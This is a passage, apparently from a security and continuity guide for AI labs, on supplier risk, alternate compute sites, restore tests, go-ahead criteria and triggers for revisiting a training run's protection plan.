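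Ordering equipment commits the site to its suppliers, sometimes for decades. WilmerHale advises finding out before procurement where equipment was made and who can see or control it. It cites an October 2026 attack on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, which warmed food until shops had to throw it away. Attackers with the same control over a data center's chillers could stop a training run. The lab can request controllers that work without a connection to their maker, but it must do so before ordering. It should also test a sample of the accelerators on delivery and refuse the rest of the shipment if their security features don't work.

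As a compromise, a lab should contract for alternate sites twelve months before a training run. Contracts signed 45 months ahead would probably name machines that will be out of date by the time of the run, and a lab that waits until a month before might find every large cluster taken. The lab should sign before it announces the date of the run, because the owner of a suitable cluster can charge more once it knows the lab has no time to look elsewhere.

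**Tests and exercises.** Starting three months before the run gives the lab time to fix any problems the restore test reveals. If the alternate site cannot read the checkpoints, engineers can still change the format. Changing it after the run starts requires another test and may require converting older checkpoints. The exercises come after the restore test so that staff rehearse with working tools. These exercises should involve the staff who will be on duty during the run, including the night shift.

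An executive who does not run the project should give the final go-ahead, working from a short list. Only some unfinished items justify a delay. The lab can start with a broken off-site connection, because a fire on the second day would destroy only two days of work, but it should set a deadline for the repair, such as day 5, when $24 million of computing would be at risk. Missing records of the original code and data justify a delay of a day or two, at $4.8 million a day, because nobody can create trustworthy records once an intruder may have altered the files.

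The operator's power tests, including a full-load run and a deliberate cut in supply, also have to come before the go-ahead.

### When to reopen the plan

A yearly review keeps the telephone numbers current, but large changes usually happen between reviews. The plan should list the events that require an immediate review and name a person who must act on each one.

A more capable model is the hardest of these to time. If tests on day 30 of a 90-day run show that the model could automate much of the lab's research, a six-month switch to SL5 started then will finish four months after the run ends. The lab therefore has to act on a forecast. If smaller trial models suggest that the large one will cross a dangerous threshold, managers should decide how to protect it before the large run starts. That may mean training it at another site or postponing the run.

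The lab should recheck every assumption about distance and independence whenever it adds an alternate site or a building, or changes operator. The new site may, for example, share a grid region or a maker of cooling controllers with the old one. The lab should also repeat the restore test at the new site and check that the staff there have been through the same vetting.

War risk can change within hours, as it did for Amazon's customers in the Emirates. Useful triggers include an attack on any data center in the region, an official warning to leave the country or an insurer's decision to withdraw cover. After any of these, the duty officer should be able to order more frequent off-site copies the same day. Managers can then decide whether to move the run.

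Near misses are easy to ignore because nothing was lost. A battery may overheat without catching fire, or a guard may stop a stranger who has already passed two locked doors. IAPS recommends that AI companies and governments share information about such events, which would help labs with short records of their own. A lab can also use its own near misses to update its risk estimate. Suppose it records three serious near misses a year and judges that one in 20 would normally end in the loss of a run. That implies a 3.7 percent chance of loss during a 90-day run, so the $20 million measure would not quite pay for itself. A fourth near miss would raise the chance to 4.9 percent, and the measure would then be worth buying if it prevented more than about four fifths of such losses.
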